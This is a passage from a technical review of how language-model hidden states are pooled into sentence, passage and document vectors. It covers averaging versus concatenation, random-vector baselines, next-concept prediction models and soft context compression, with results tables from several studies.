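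For grammar, concatenating the last six tokens gave scores above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging them lowered the scores, though they stayed above 0.4. For meaning, averaging the last three tokens did better than concatenating them. Acevedo and colleagues explain that paraphrases express the same content in a different order, so averaging makes them look more alike by discarding the order. In an informal test of the last token alone, they found similar patterns but a weaker signal.

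Concatenation does better partly because the experiment matches sentences that have the same part of speech at each position, so concatenation always compares nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. It would probably do worse on sentences with the same grammar but different lengths. Averaging still preserves some of the signal, which fits the earlier suggestion that individual hidden states hold some information about grammar.

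### Averaging text that the model writes

A model's hidden states may behave differently when it is writing than when it is reading. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and prompted it to imagine each scene. They pooled the hidden states of each 128-token response into one vector, then checked whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images that a separate vision model also represented as similar. On their measure of this agreement, 1 is perfect and unrelated vectors score about 0.

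| Vector | Agreement with images |
|---|---|
| Mean of generated tokens | 0.41 |
| Max of generated tokens | 0.35 |
| Best single generated token | 0.29 |
| Mean of prompt tokens | 0.18 |

The last generated token is a weak baseline here because the text is cut off after 128 tokens, whether or not it is finished. But the mean of the generated tokens also beat the best single position, so the cutoff can't explain its advantage. Blends of the first, middle and final thirds did better than any one third, which suggests that different parts of the text contain different information about the scene. For the prompt, the mean was only about as good as the best tokens near the end.

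These results provide little evidence about whether a caption's vector is the sum of its parts, because the averaged vector represents a longer text that includes facts missing from the caption. In one example, the caption names a closed power station, and the model supplies its location, Dublin. Wang and colleagues also note that the model can't continue writing from the averaged vector, probably because such averages are unlike any state that occurs during generation.

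### Ranking sentences and continuing them need different information

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger difference when they averaged attention values, the vectors that attention passes between positions, instead of hidden states. For a set S of layers, their sentence vector is

V = (1/|S|) Σ (1/n) Σ vᵢˡ,

where vᵢˡ is the value at token i in layer l, and the sums run over layers and tokens. The table shows average scores on the 14 tasks, before and after the researchers trained the models to produce sentence vectors.

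| Vector | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| Mean of hidden states | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Mean of values | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Mean of hidden states, after training | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| Mean of values, after training | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The 19-point lead of values over hidden states is surprising, because a value is a fixed matrix times the rescaled hidden state. The average value is therefore the same matrix times the average rescaled hidden state, so it can't contain any information that this average lacks. Queries and keys are also matrices times the rescaled states, and in a separate comparison their averages scored 37.1, against 50.9 for values and 32.4 for unscaled hidden states. Rescaling alone probably explains only a small part of the lead. Most of it seems to come from the value matrix, which may amplify content that is useful to later positions and shrink the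 rest.

The scores after training support this reading. The lead fell to less than one point in Llama and reversed in Qwen, so the hidden states must have contained the necessary information in a form that cosine similarity didn't capture. But the choice of rule can still matter after training. *M3DR* (2025) compares two versions of a Gemma 3 model for finding document pages. The version with last-token pooling scored 49.3 on a ranking measure, while the version with averaging scored 35.9.

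Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for next-token prediction. A classifier trained on hidden states was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than one trained on averaged values. In a second test, they ranked possible tokens using the model's own output vectors. The score was 1 if the right token always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. For the next token, the last hidden state scored above 0.7, values about 0.5, and a weighted average of hidden states below 0.2. For tokens two and three places ahead, values scored 0.10 to 0.15 higher than both alternatives.

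That last result needs caution because the test's formula weights the values using a query from the later position. This query depends on words that come after the text being summarised, which the last hidden state has no access to. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues describe the weights as uniform, so it isn't clear how much this helped the values. The result for the next token is easier to interpret, and the training objective would lead one to expect it.

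A vector that works well for ranking sentences can therefore work badly for continuing them. "The committee has approved the merger" and "The merger has the committee's approval" should have nearly the same vector in a search engine. But a model might continue the first with "between" and the second with "for", so it needs a vector that distinguishes them. Conversely, the merger and operation examples can have similar last states despite their different meanings, because the next word is the same. A high score on similarity tasks is thus no evidence that a model could use the vector in place of the sentence.

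Similarly, a direction or pooling rule that detects a property well may be poor at changing a model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for steering the model toward them. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer than the detection direction to the plain difference between the two groups' averages. Agarwal also found that pooling rules with high detection scores had little effect when used for steering. Both results are examples of the "predict/control discrepancy" that Wattenberg and Viégas describe.

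### Random vectors do well on similarity tests

Researchers usually test sentence similarity by having people rate how close pairs of sentences are in meaning, then correlating the ratings with the cosines between the sentences' vectors. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, ran this test on vectors with no learned meaning. They gave each token a vector of 768 random numbers and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. They also tried weighting each token by log(N/d), where N is the total number of documents and d is the number that contain the token. Like the rule of Arora and colleagues, this gives common words less weight.

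| Vectors | Plain average | Weighted average | Weighted and standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| BERT | 61.3 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

The numbers are average correlations multiplied by 100. Standardising gives every coordinate the same average and spread. With the same treatment, random vectors came within 3.4 points of BERT and beat BERT's plain average by 5 points.

Random vectors work because the cosine between two pooled vectors measures how many words the sentences share. Two long random vectors are almost at right angles, so a word adds to the cosine only if it occurs in both sentences. "The dog chased cats" and "The man sold cars" share one word in four and have a cosine of about 0.25. Giving common words less weight brings this close to 0, because the shared word is "the". "The cats chased dog" would still have a cosine of 1 with "The dog chased cats". Many pairs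 in these tests evidently need little more than a count of shared rare words, so a pooled vector can score well without containing anything about how the words combine.

Other tasks are harder to do well on with random vectors. When Stankevičius and Lukoševičius grouped short texts by topic, random vectors reached at most 49.5 percent accuracy and BERT 63.4. On classification, plain averages of random vectors scored 69.5 percent and BERT 79.9, and weighting by frequency lowered both. The similarity tests can still separate strong models from weak ones, since SimCSE, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, scored 81.5 on them. But a rule should at least beat weighted random vectors before anyone claims that it composes sentence meaning, and few comparisons in this field include them.

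## How are sentence vectors combined into section and document vectors?

The simplest way to get a document vector is to pool the tokens of each sentence, then pool the sentence vectors. The result can depend on where the sentence boundaries fall, even if the hidden states stay the same.

### Pooling twice

Suppose one sentence has two tokens with the values 1 and 3, and another has four tokens that all have the value 8. The sentence means are 2 and 8, and the mean of those is 5. But the mean of all six tokens is 36/6, or 6. Weighting each sentence mean by its number of tokens restores this result:

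(2 × 2 + 4 × 8) / 6 = 6.

A program that pools in stages therefore has to keep each segment's token count along with its vector. It can then combine sentence vectors into section vectors, and section vectors into a document vector that exactly equals the mean of the document's token vectors.

The two results reflect different assumptions about whether longer sentences matter more, though length is a poor guide to importance. The token mean gives a 40-token sentence ten times the weight of a four-token one, so a long list of names can outweigh "The court disagreed." The mean of sentence means gives both sentences the same weight, so a page of short headings can outweigh the text beneath them. Sections can also be weighted equally, but then the only sentence in a one-sentence section gets fifty times the weight of a sentence in a fifty-sentence section.

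Taking the maximum gives 8 whether it is done in one step or two, and requires no counts. However, the first sentence has no effect on the result. Adding sentences can also never lower a maximum, so vectors of long documents tend to have larger values.

An attention-weighted average of all the tokens in a section or document can also be computed exactly from its sentence averages, if each sentence average is weighted by the total weight of its tokens. Attention results from separate segments can be merged this way for a single query. A system that computes new weights from the sentence vectors will generally produce a different vector.

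With a nonlinear rule, pooling in two steps can give a different result from pooling in one, even when the token counts are known. Suppose the rule adds its inputs and applies tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For tokens with values 0.5, 0.5 and 1, pooling in one step gives tanh(2), or 0.96. If the first two tokens form one sentence and the third forms another, each sentence has the value tanh(1), or 0.76, and pooling the sentences gives tanh(0.76 + 0.76), or 0.91.

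The best-scoring rule in PoolBench also pools twice, but it provides little evidence about how to weight sentences. Agarwal divided each passage into four chunks of equal length, averaged each chunk, and averaged the four results. When the chunks are exactly equal, this gives the token mean. In a 300-token passage it gives nearly the same result, because the last chunk is at most about three tokens shorter than the others. Yet the rule scored 0.010 higher than the token mean, a gap that wasn't statistically significant. The gap might come from toxicity and deference, the two concepts with much shorter texts. A 13-token text splits into chunks of four, four, four and one, so its last token gets a quarter of the total weight. But those two concepts would have to improve by about 0.08 each to account for the whole gap.

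### One rule for words and sentences

Hermann and Blunsom (2014), in *Multilingual Models for Compositional Distributed Semantics*, applied the same composition rule at both levels. They computed a vector for each sentence from its word vectors, then treated the sentence vectors as if they were words and computed a document vector in the same way. They tried two rules:

- **ADD:** f(x) = Σ xᵢ
- **BI:** f(x) = Σ tanh(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ)

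ADD ignores word order. BI depends on which words are adjacent but not on their order within each pair, so reversing a sentence changes only the first term of the sum.

The training data consisted of TED talks and their translations. Training moved each sentence's vector toward its translation's vector and away from the vectors of unrelated sentences. Some models were also trained to match whole documents to their translations. Hermann and Blunsom then trained a classifier to assign topics to the English talks and tested it on talks in 11 other languages. The table shows the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

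| Rule | Trained on sentences | Trained on sentences and documents |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| BI | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With ADD, the second stage of pooling can't explain the gain, because adding up the sentence vectors gives the same result as adding up all the word vectors. The gain must come from training, which adjusted the word vectors so that their sum over a whole talk was informative.

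BI didn't benefit from document training, and its second stage may lose too much information. Each number in the vector of a ten-word sentence can be as large as 10, and tanh(5) is already 0.9999, so for sentences with large values, the document vector would contain little more than the sign of each number. Translating the talks and classifying the translations scored 0.47 on average, better than any of these four models.

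### Reading passages separately can help with search

The average of a document's sentence vectors can differ from the average of its token vectors if the model processes each passage separately, or if a program rescales every vector to the same length before averaging.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, analyse the average of k sentence vectors of length 1. Let D be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between pairs of sentences. They prove that the average distance between the sentences and their mean is

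1 − √( 1 − D(k − 1)/k ).

The square root is the length of the mean vector, which equals the mean vector's average cosine with the sentence vectors. For ten sentence vectors at right angles to one another, D is 1 and the average cosine is √0.1, or about 0.32. If the ten sentences share a topic and D is 0.3, the average cosine is 0.85. A single vector therefore represents a focused text much better than a text that covers many topics.

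Gao and colleagues tested this on a real embedding model, bge-large, by joining ten sentences from scientific articles and encoding the result. The sentences were consecutive, spaced apart or chosen at random. The more the sentences differed from one another, the further their vectors were on average from the vector of the joined text, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

This is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems. No vector has a higher average cosine to the sentence vectors than their mean, so any document vector would have to move away from its sentences as they became more diverse, however the model computed it. Comparing the joined text's vector with the mean of the sentence vectors would test averaging more directly.

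Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, show that encoding passages separately can improve search. They split long documents into passages, encoded each one alone, and averaged the passage vectors into one document vector, without training the encoders any further. The table shows results for an encoder based on Dream, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The first column is the average over eight tests. The second is the share of searches that ranked the right document first when the answer was a passkey hidden in a text of more than 4,000 tokens. The third is a ranking score for questions about stories.

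| Document vector | Average | Passkey in long text | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document encoded at once | 63.4 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mean of 128-token passages | 61.2 | 33.3 | 60.4 |
| Mean of 512-token passages | 76.3 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| Mean of 1,024-token passages | 81.9 | 90.0 | 65.0 |
| Max of 1,024-token passages | 64.6 | 100.0 | 26.7 |

Averaging the vectors of 1,024-token passages also raised the overall score by 15 to 17 points in encoders based on Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Very short passages did worse, probably because they give the encoder too little context. Taking the maximum found every passkey but did badly on stories, perhaps because a passkey stands out from the surrounding filler, while the relevant part of a story doesn't stand out from the rest.

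The average of a document's passage vectors can still reveal that one passage is relevant to a query. Suppose a document has M passages whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. One passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the query and the rest have 0. The mean has length 1/√M, so its cosine with the query is 0.8/√M. For 16 passages this is 0.2, which is a quarter of the relevant passage's own score but still higher than the 0 for a document with no relevant passage.

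Lyu and colleagues measure this kind of dilution as

(m − s) / (m − a),

where m is the query's similarity to the best passage, a is its average similarity to all passages, and s is its similarity to the document vector. The result is 0 if the document vector matches the query as well as the best passage does, and 1 if it does no better than the average passage. In the 16-passage example it is 0.8. Averaging separate passages gave less dilution than encoding the document at once in 92.8 percent of 12,779 cases.

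Dilution may not explain the baseline's low score. Lyu and colleagues also tried encoding the text before pooling it by passage, which scored 81.5, almost as high as encoding the passages separately. If the passages are equal in length, averaging these in-context passage vectors should give nearly the same result as an ordinary average over the whole document. A baseline that used such an average should therefore have scored about the same, not 18 points lower. The baseline must have differed in some other way, such as its pooling rule or how much text it encoded.

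The passkey scores would fit a baseline that read only the first 4,096 tokens. The long texts have about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. If the passkey is equally likely to be anywhere, the first 4,096 tokens would include it in about a half, a quarter and an eighth of these texts, respectively, or 29 percent on average. Dream and Mistral both scored 30. This is only a guess, but if it's right, much of the gain came from reading the rest of the document.

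These results support averaging separate passage vectors for search. They also show that a document's own vector differed from that average, because replacing one with the other improved the search.

Late chunking, which pools each passage after the model has read the text around it, remains the main alternative for passage vectors. The model may still see only part of a document. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, for example, splits documents longer than the model's limit, such as 8,192 tokens, into as few windows as possible and pools passages within each window. *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026) describes several newer methods. One computes a text's vector partly from related documents. Another trains the encoder with passages from the same document as competing search results, which should reduce the risk that shared context makes those passages too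 similar to tell apart.

### Models that predict the next unit

A language model can also keep a sequence of segment vectors and learn to predict the next one, without ever combining them into a single document vector. Four recent systems use this idea in different ways:

- Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, predict one sentence at a time.
- ConceptLM, by Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, predicts a vector for every four tokens.
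- The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) applies a similar method to a model with 8.9 billion parameters.
- Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, use such predictions only during training.

| System | Unit | Boundaries | Role when the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | Sentence | Follow the text | Predicted vector replaces token-by-token prediction, and a decoder turns it into words |
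| ConceptLM | Mean of four hidden states | Every four tokens | Model adds the predicted vector to its token vectors |
| NCP-ArchPreview | Mean of four hidden states | Every four tokens | Model adds the predicted vector to its token vectors |
| Hierarchical Latent Prediction | Attention-weighted combination of recent hidden states | Overlapping windows | None |

The Large Concept Model reads a sequence of sentence vectors and predicts the next one. The vectors come from SONAR, an existing encoder and decoder that can turn a sentence in any of 200 languages into a vector and back into words. According to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), SONAR computes a text's vector by averaging the encoder's outputs. Barrault and colleagues trained versions of the Large Concept Model with 1.6 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

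InfoQ (2025) reported that the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Large Concept Model did better than Llama-3.1-8B on XLSum, a multilingual summarisation test, without training on the task. But the two models had different training data, and SONAR's broad language coverage may account for some of the advantage. Meta acknowledged that there was "still a long path" to matching the best language models of the time.

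In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained several kinds of model on the same simple children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the stories each model wrote. The table gives the largest models' scores out of 10.

| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
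| Large Concept Model, diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Large Concept Model, regression | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The regression version minimises the squared distance between its prediction and the actual next sentence's vector, which probably explains its low scores. If a story could continue equally well with "The dog barked" or "The dog ran away", the best single prediction is halfway between their vectors, and that point may not correspond to a sensible sentence. The diffusion version starts with random noise and removes it in steps, so it can settle on one of the two.

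SONAR-LLM also predicts a sentence vector, but it passes the vector through SONAR's fixed decoder and is trained to raise the probability that the decoder gives to the words of the actual next sentence. This works much better than either version of the Large Concept Model, but worse than predicting tokens. The comparison with the token model isn't perfectly even, because the largest SONAR-LLM had about 700 million trainable parameters and the token model had 900 million. Short children's stories also give a sentence-level model little chance to benefit from its shorter sequences. Dragunov and colleagues calculate that, for models of 600 million parameters, SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token model only on texts longer than about 4,096 tokens.

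Exact details are a particular weakness. When Dragunov and colleagues trained a larger SONAR-LLM to find numbers in long texts, it got 21.6 percent right. Training the decoder as well raised this to 41 percent, so the sentence vectors probably contained more of the digits than the original decoder could recover.

ConceptLM groups every four tokens into a unit, regardless of grammar. If "The committee has approved the merger today" has seven tokens, the first unit is "The committee has approved" and the second is "the merger today" plus the next token. These units are closer in size to phrases than to sentences. The GPT-2 versions pool tokens before the first layer, so each unit's vector is the average of four input embeddings.

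The model predicts the next unit's average from the averages of earlier units. It divides the vector into parts, learns 64 typical values for each part, and builds its prediction from weighted averages of these values. It then adds the prediction to the hidden states at the following tokens, which it still processes separately.

Liu and colleagues compared ConceptLM with ordinary GPT-2 models and with versions with two extra layers to match ConceptLM's size. They also tested ContextLM, an earlier model that uses pooled vectors without training them to match the next unit. The table shows perplexity on web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

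| Model | 124 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22.04 | 14.99 |
| GPT-2 with two extra layers | 21.22 | 14.94 |
| ContextLM | 20.68 | 14.60 |
| ConceptLM | 20.56 | 14.40 |

ContextLM already had most of ConceptLM's advantage over the size-matched model, so giving the model a path for coarser information seems to matter more than explicitly predicting the next unit. The gains also look small in a strong existing model. After further training of Llama-3.1-8B on 9.6 billion tokens, the version with predicted units averaged 0.4 points higher than the ordinary version across four benchmarks.

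NCP-ArchPreview, the larger version, averages the hidden states in groups of four after 16 layers. It then uses 8 additional layers to predict the next group's average, and adds the prediction to the token vectors in the remaining 16 layers. The Intern-NCP Team trained it on the same 5.73 trillion tokens as OLMo-3-7B, an open token-level model. NCP-ArchPreview reached OLMo's final training loss after 51.3 percent of the tokens. Its average benchmark score was 2.45 points higher than OLMo's after the first stage of training, but only 0.59 points higher after the second, when it scored slightly lower than OLMo on code.

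NCP-ArchPreview has about 2 billion more parameters than OLMo, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* also gives a fairer comparison over the first 200 billion training tokens. NCP-ArchPreview did better than a token-only model that used the same amount of computation, and it nearly matched a token-only model with the same number of parameters while using 85 percent as much computation. Pooling therefore reduces the computation needed to use the extra parameters, since the added layers process only a quarter as many positions. Part of the gain also came from new connections between layers, which don't depend on pooling.

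Shi and colleagues pool the most recent hidden states with attention and train a small network to predict what this pooled vector will be several tokens later. After training, they discard the pooling and the small network and use the model normally. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The model trained only to predict the next token solved 8.77 percent of the problems on average, and the one also trained to predict pooled vectors solved 11.33 percent. A model trained to predict individual hidden states instead solved 10.58 percent, so pooling accounts for less than a third of the gain.

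These systems are evidence that training can make segment vectors useful to a model. They are much weaker evidence that the vectors can replace text, because only the Large Concept Model and SONAR-LLM remove the original tokens, and both did worse than the token model in the controlled comparison. ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview keep the tokens, so they could improve even if their four-token averages lost half the tokens' information.

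*Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) describes another design, in which a document's plan is a sequence of vectors. An encoder reads the text in fixed blocks, and the average of its outputs for one block becomes the vector used to write the next. A diffusion model learns to generate these vectors, and a separate decoder turns each into text. Each vector summarises everything before the block it is used to write, but does not determine what that block will contain.

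### Do ordinary models have paragraph vectors?

None of this shows that an ordinary language model forms vectors for paragraphs or sections. *PARASCOPES* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looked for such vectors in Llama-3.2-3B by trying to recover the next paragraph from the hidden states at a paragraph break, before the model had written any of it.

Their first method copies these hidden states into a fresh run of Llama containing only a paragraph break, then lets the model continue. It copies the state at every layer, so it transfers a stack of vectors. The second method trains a linear map (a matrix plus a constant) from the hidden states to the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph, then uses SONAR's decoder to turn the result into text.

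The table compares both methods with running Llama again on the full preceding text. Similarity is the cosine between an embedding model's vectors for the recovered and original paragraphs. The other columns show how often GPT-4o-mini judged the paragraphs to have at least a related subject, or to share details with some supporting facts.

| Method | Similarity | Related subject | Shared details |
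|---|---|---|---|
| Copy states into Llama | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Map states to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Give Llama the full text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Starting from a blank context gave a similarity of 0.20, and revealing the first five tokens of the real paragraph raised it to 0.50. With ten tokens, the subject was related 51 percent of the time. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the states at the break contain about as much information as the next 5 to 10 tokens. The linear map recovers the general subject more often than copying the states does. Copying sometimes recovers specific facts but often misses the subject altogether.

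Some of this information may be about the whole document rather than the next paragraph. Each text began with a prompt that named its title and topics. A linear map could learn to extract the document's topic and produce a typical paragraph about it, which would easily outperform a blank context. Comparing the recovered paragraph with other paragraphs from the same document would show how much of the information is specific to the next paragraph.

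In a second experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-9B to write two paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They copied the hidden states from tokens around the paragraph break and measured how similar the text generated from them was to the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 just after it. The prompt had already named both subjects, so the document's general topic can't explain this jump.

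In the blockchain example, similarity to the first paragraph fell from about 0.5 before the break to between 0.2 and 0.3 at the break. The state at the break seems useful mainly for starting the next paragraph, not for summarising the last one, so it is a poor candidate for a paragraph vector built from the sentences already read. However, the state might also contain a summary that a test based on what the model writes next would miss.

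The evidence for a document-level plan is weaker. Pochinkov and colleagues had a larger model outline each complete text, then trained a linear map from Llama's states at the end of the prompt to the outline's SONAR vector. Of the recovered outlines, 54 percent matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24 percent shared even minimal details. The subject match doesn't require a plan, because the prompt contained the title and topics. Llama may have no outline at that point, or the outline may be spread over many positions. An ordinary transformer has little need to collect it in one place, because attention gives it access to every earlier token.

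## Can a model use pooled vectors in place of the text?

Soft context compression replaces the text with a short sequence of vectors, called soft tokens, and trains a model to answer from them. The results are much better than those of Aljaafari and colleagues, who pooled vectors inside models without this training.

### From text to soft tokens

Feldman and Artzi use one of the simplest designs. An encoder, which is itself a language model, reads the whole text and produces a hidden state hᵢ for each token. The program divides the text into blocks of r tokens and averages each block, so the vector for block k is

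zₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ hᵢ  (over the tokens i in block Sₖ).

A learned matrix then multiplies each average to produce a soft token, a step called projection. A second language model, the decoder, reads the soft tokens followed by a question. The compression ratio is r. At 4×, a ten-token sentence becomes three soft tokens, and the last one averages only two hidden states.

Before training the compressor, Feldman and Artzi fine-tune the model to answer questions from the full text, and they keep this version as a teacher. The encoder and decoder start as copies of the same model. Training adjusts both to minimise

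Σ KL(Qᵢ ‖ Pᵢ),

summed over the tokens of the answer. Qᵢ is the teacher's distribution for answer token i given the full text, and Pᵢ is the decoder's distribution given the soft tokens. Substitutability itself thus becomes the training objective, though only for the kinds of questions in the training data and not for any prompt that might follow.

### How much of the text's benefit survives

The tests cover six sets of reading-comprehension questions, three of which supplied no training data. The texts average 375 tokens. F1 scores measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B scored 74.3 with the full text and 23.1 with no text, because it already knew or could guess some answers. With averaged soft tokens, it scored 71.7 at 4× compression, 63.9 at 16× and 47.9 at 128×.

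Comparing these figures directly with 74.3 would be too generous, since the model gets 23.1 for free. Feldman and Artzi therefore use a teacher-normalised score:

(score with soft tokens − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text).

This ratio is 1 if the soft tokens are as useful as the text and 0 if they are useless. It is 0.95 (48.6/51.3) at 4× compression and 0.80 at 16×. At 128×, a 375-token text becomes three vectors and the ratio is 0.48, so those three vectors provide nearly half the benefit of having the text.

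How well pooled vectors replace the text depends on the question. At 128× compression, the normalised score is 0.64 on HotpotQA, whose questions require two paragraphs, but 0.37 on SQuAD, whose questions concern a single passage. The amount of compression can't explain the gap, because the average text in either set becomes two vectors and the HotpotQA texts are longer. Perhaps HotpotQA's answers are more often the main subject of a paragraph, while SQuAD asks about details.

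Larger models lose less. At 16×, the normalised score rises steadily from 0.68 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B. Aljaafari and colleagues concluded the opposite, on mixed evidence, about pooling without training. Longer texts are somewhat harder. On single documents averaging almost 5,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.89 at 4×, 0.67 at 16× and 0.42 at 128×.

Deleting tokens works much less well than averaging them. LLMLingua2 shortens a text by dropping its less important words. When it compressed texts 4×, Qwen3-8B scored 42.5, or 0.38 after normalisation. However, the comparison favours averaging, because Qwen3-8B was not trained on the shortened texts.

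### Averages and compression tokens

Instead of averaging, most earlier systems add L/r special compression tokens to the end of a text of L tokens and use the final hidden states at those positions as the soft tokens. Training can then determine what information each compression token collects. In the usual left-to-right version, a compression token can't attend to later ones, so the first three vectors are the same whether the encoder produces three or thirty. Feldman and Artzi also tried letting all the compression tokens attend to one another, so the vectors can depend on how many there are. The table gives the F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, with a separately trained compressor for each ratio.

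| Soft tokens | 4× | 16× | 128× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of blocks | 71.7 | 63.9 | 47.9 |
| Compression tokens, left to right | 67.0 | 56.2 | 47.5 |
| Compression tokens that see one another | 69.2 | 60.3 | 46.9 |

Averaging is clearly better at the two lower ratios, and the methods are nearly tied at 128×. But in Llama-3.2-1B, averaging did worse than both kinds of compression token at 16× and 128×.

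Surprisingly, a fixed average can beat a method that learns what to collect. One explanation is that averaging gives each soft token a definite stretch of text to represent, while training has to determine what each compression token represents. But the encoders also differ. The one that produces the averages reads the text in both directions, while the compression tokens come after a text read from left to right. Feldman and Artzi conclude that reading in both directions is critical, but their experiments don't separate its effect from that of averaging.

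### Which parts need training?

Feldman and Artzi repeated the averaging experiment with Gemma2-2B, leaving out one part of the training at a time. Their F1 scores give these teacher-normalised scores:

| Version | 4× | 16× | 128× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder trained | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| No encoder, only token embeddings | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

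Freezing the decoder lowers F1 by 3.6 points on average over six ratios. An unmodified decoder can therefore work quite well from pooled vectors if the encoder is trained to produce vectors it can use. Freezing the encoder lowers F1 by 13.3 points.

The frozen encoder does slightly worse overall than no encoder at all, which is odd for a pretrained language model. This is probably because Feldman and Artzi let each token attend to later ones, which the encoder was not trained to do. Its hidden states may therefore be poor, so the 13.3-point loss is weak evidence about averages of a language model's ordinary hidden states.

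Of the four versions, the one with no encoder comes closest to building a vector from its parts, because token embeddings don't depend on context. Averaging four embeddings discards their order, but a trained decoder still gets 74 percent of the text's benefit. That is plausible, since "approved", "committee", "has" and "the" form only one natural English phrase. The benefit falls to 25 percent for blocks of 128 tokens, which could be ordered in far more ways.

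*SeDeM* (Haghifam, Cong and Sun, 2026) runs an ordinary frozen encoder on segments of 128 tokens, takes the hidden states from a middle layer, and stores the average of every four. When a question arrives, a selector picks the relevant segments, and a small trained network expands each of their averages back into four hidden states, which enter the decoder at a middle layer. Answers were worse when the decoder received the averages directly. The averages evidently contained useful information in a form that the decoder couldn't easily use, much as in the toy example where a feature was present but below a threshold.

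With a 3-billion-parameter model, this system also beat a version fine-tuned on the full text in three of four question sets. Haghifam and colleagues trained the selector with labels showing which segments held the evidence, so most of the irrelevant material never reached the decoder. The result therefore doesn't show that the averages contained more information than the text.

### Training on almost 400 billion tokens

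By a rough calculation, Feldman and Artzi trained their compressors on 0.6 billion tokens of text, mostly paired with questions. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) used several hundred times as much in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*. Their Latent Context Language Models combine a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder with a 4-billion-parameter decoder, and each model was trained on nearly 400 billion tokens, counting those that either the encoder or the decoder processed.

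The training texts alternate between compressed and ordinary stretches, and the decoder learns to predict the tokens of the ordinary ones. The researchers first train the small network between encoder and decoder, then the encoder, then the decoder. Training all three from the start worked less well, apparently because the decoder received vectors it couldn't use and large corrections damaged both models. Keeping the decoder frozen throughout also gave substantially worse results, whereas in Feldman and Artzi's experiment it lowered scores by only a few points.

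The table shows percentages of correct answers or similar scores. RULER uses artificial tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a long text, LongHealth asks multiple-choice questions about patient records, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The full-text column gives scores for the original decoder, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Test | Full text | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 94.5 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 77.0 |
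| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.5 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| LongHealth | 76.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 81.3 |

The GSM8K result is the most impressive, because nearly every word of a mathematics problem can matter and the whole prompt was compressed. At 16× compression, a 96-token problem becomes six vectors, yet the model solved 81 percent of the problems. The decoder also kept most of its ability to read uncompressed text. On such text, the decoder from the 16× model scored 93.4 on the shorter RULER tasks, about one point below the original, and 89.1 on the longer ones, 4.4 points below.

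At 4× compression, pooling isn't clearly better than discarding part of the KV cache. KVzip, which needs no compressor training, has the model repeat the text and keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention. On the shorter RULER tasks it scored 94.4 at 4×, slightly above the pooled vectors. At 16× its score fell to 62.7, and it solved no GSM8K problems. Other cache methods did better than pooling on LongHealth even at 16×, so the advantage of pooling depends on the task as well as the compression ratio.

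### Why a trained average can lose so little

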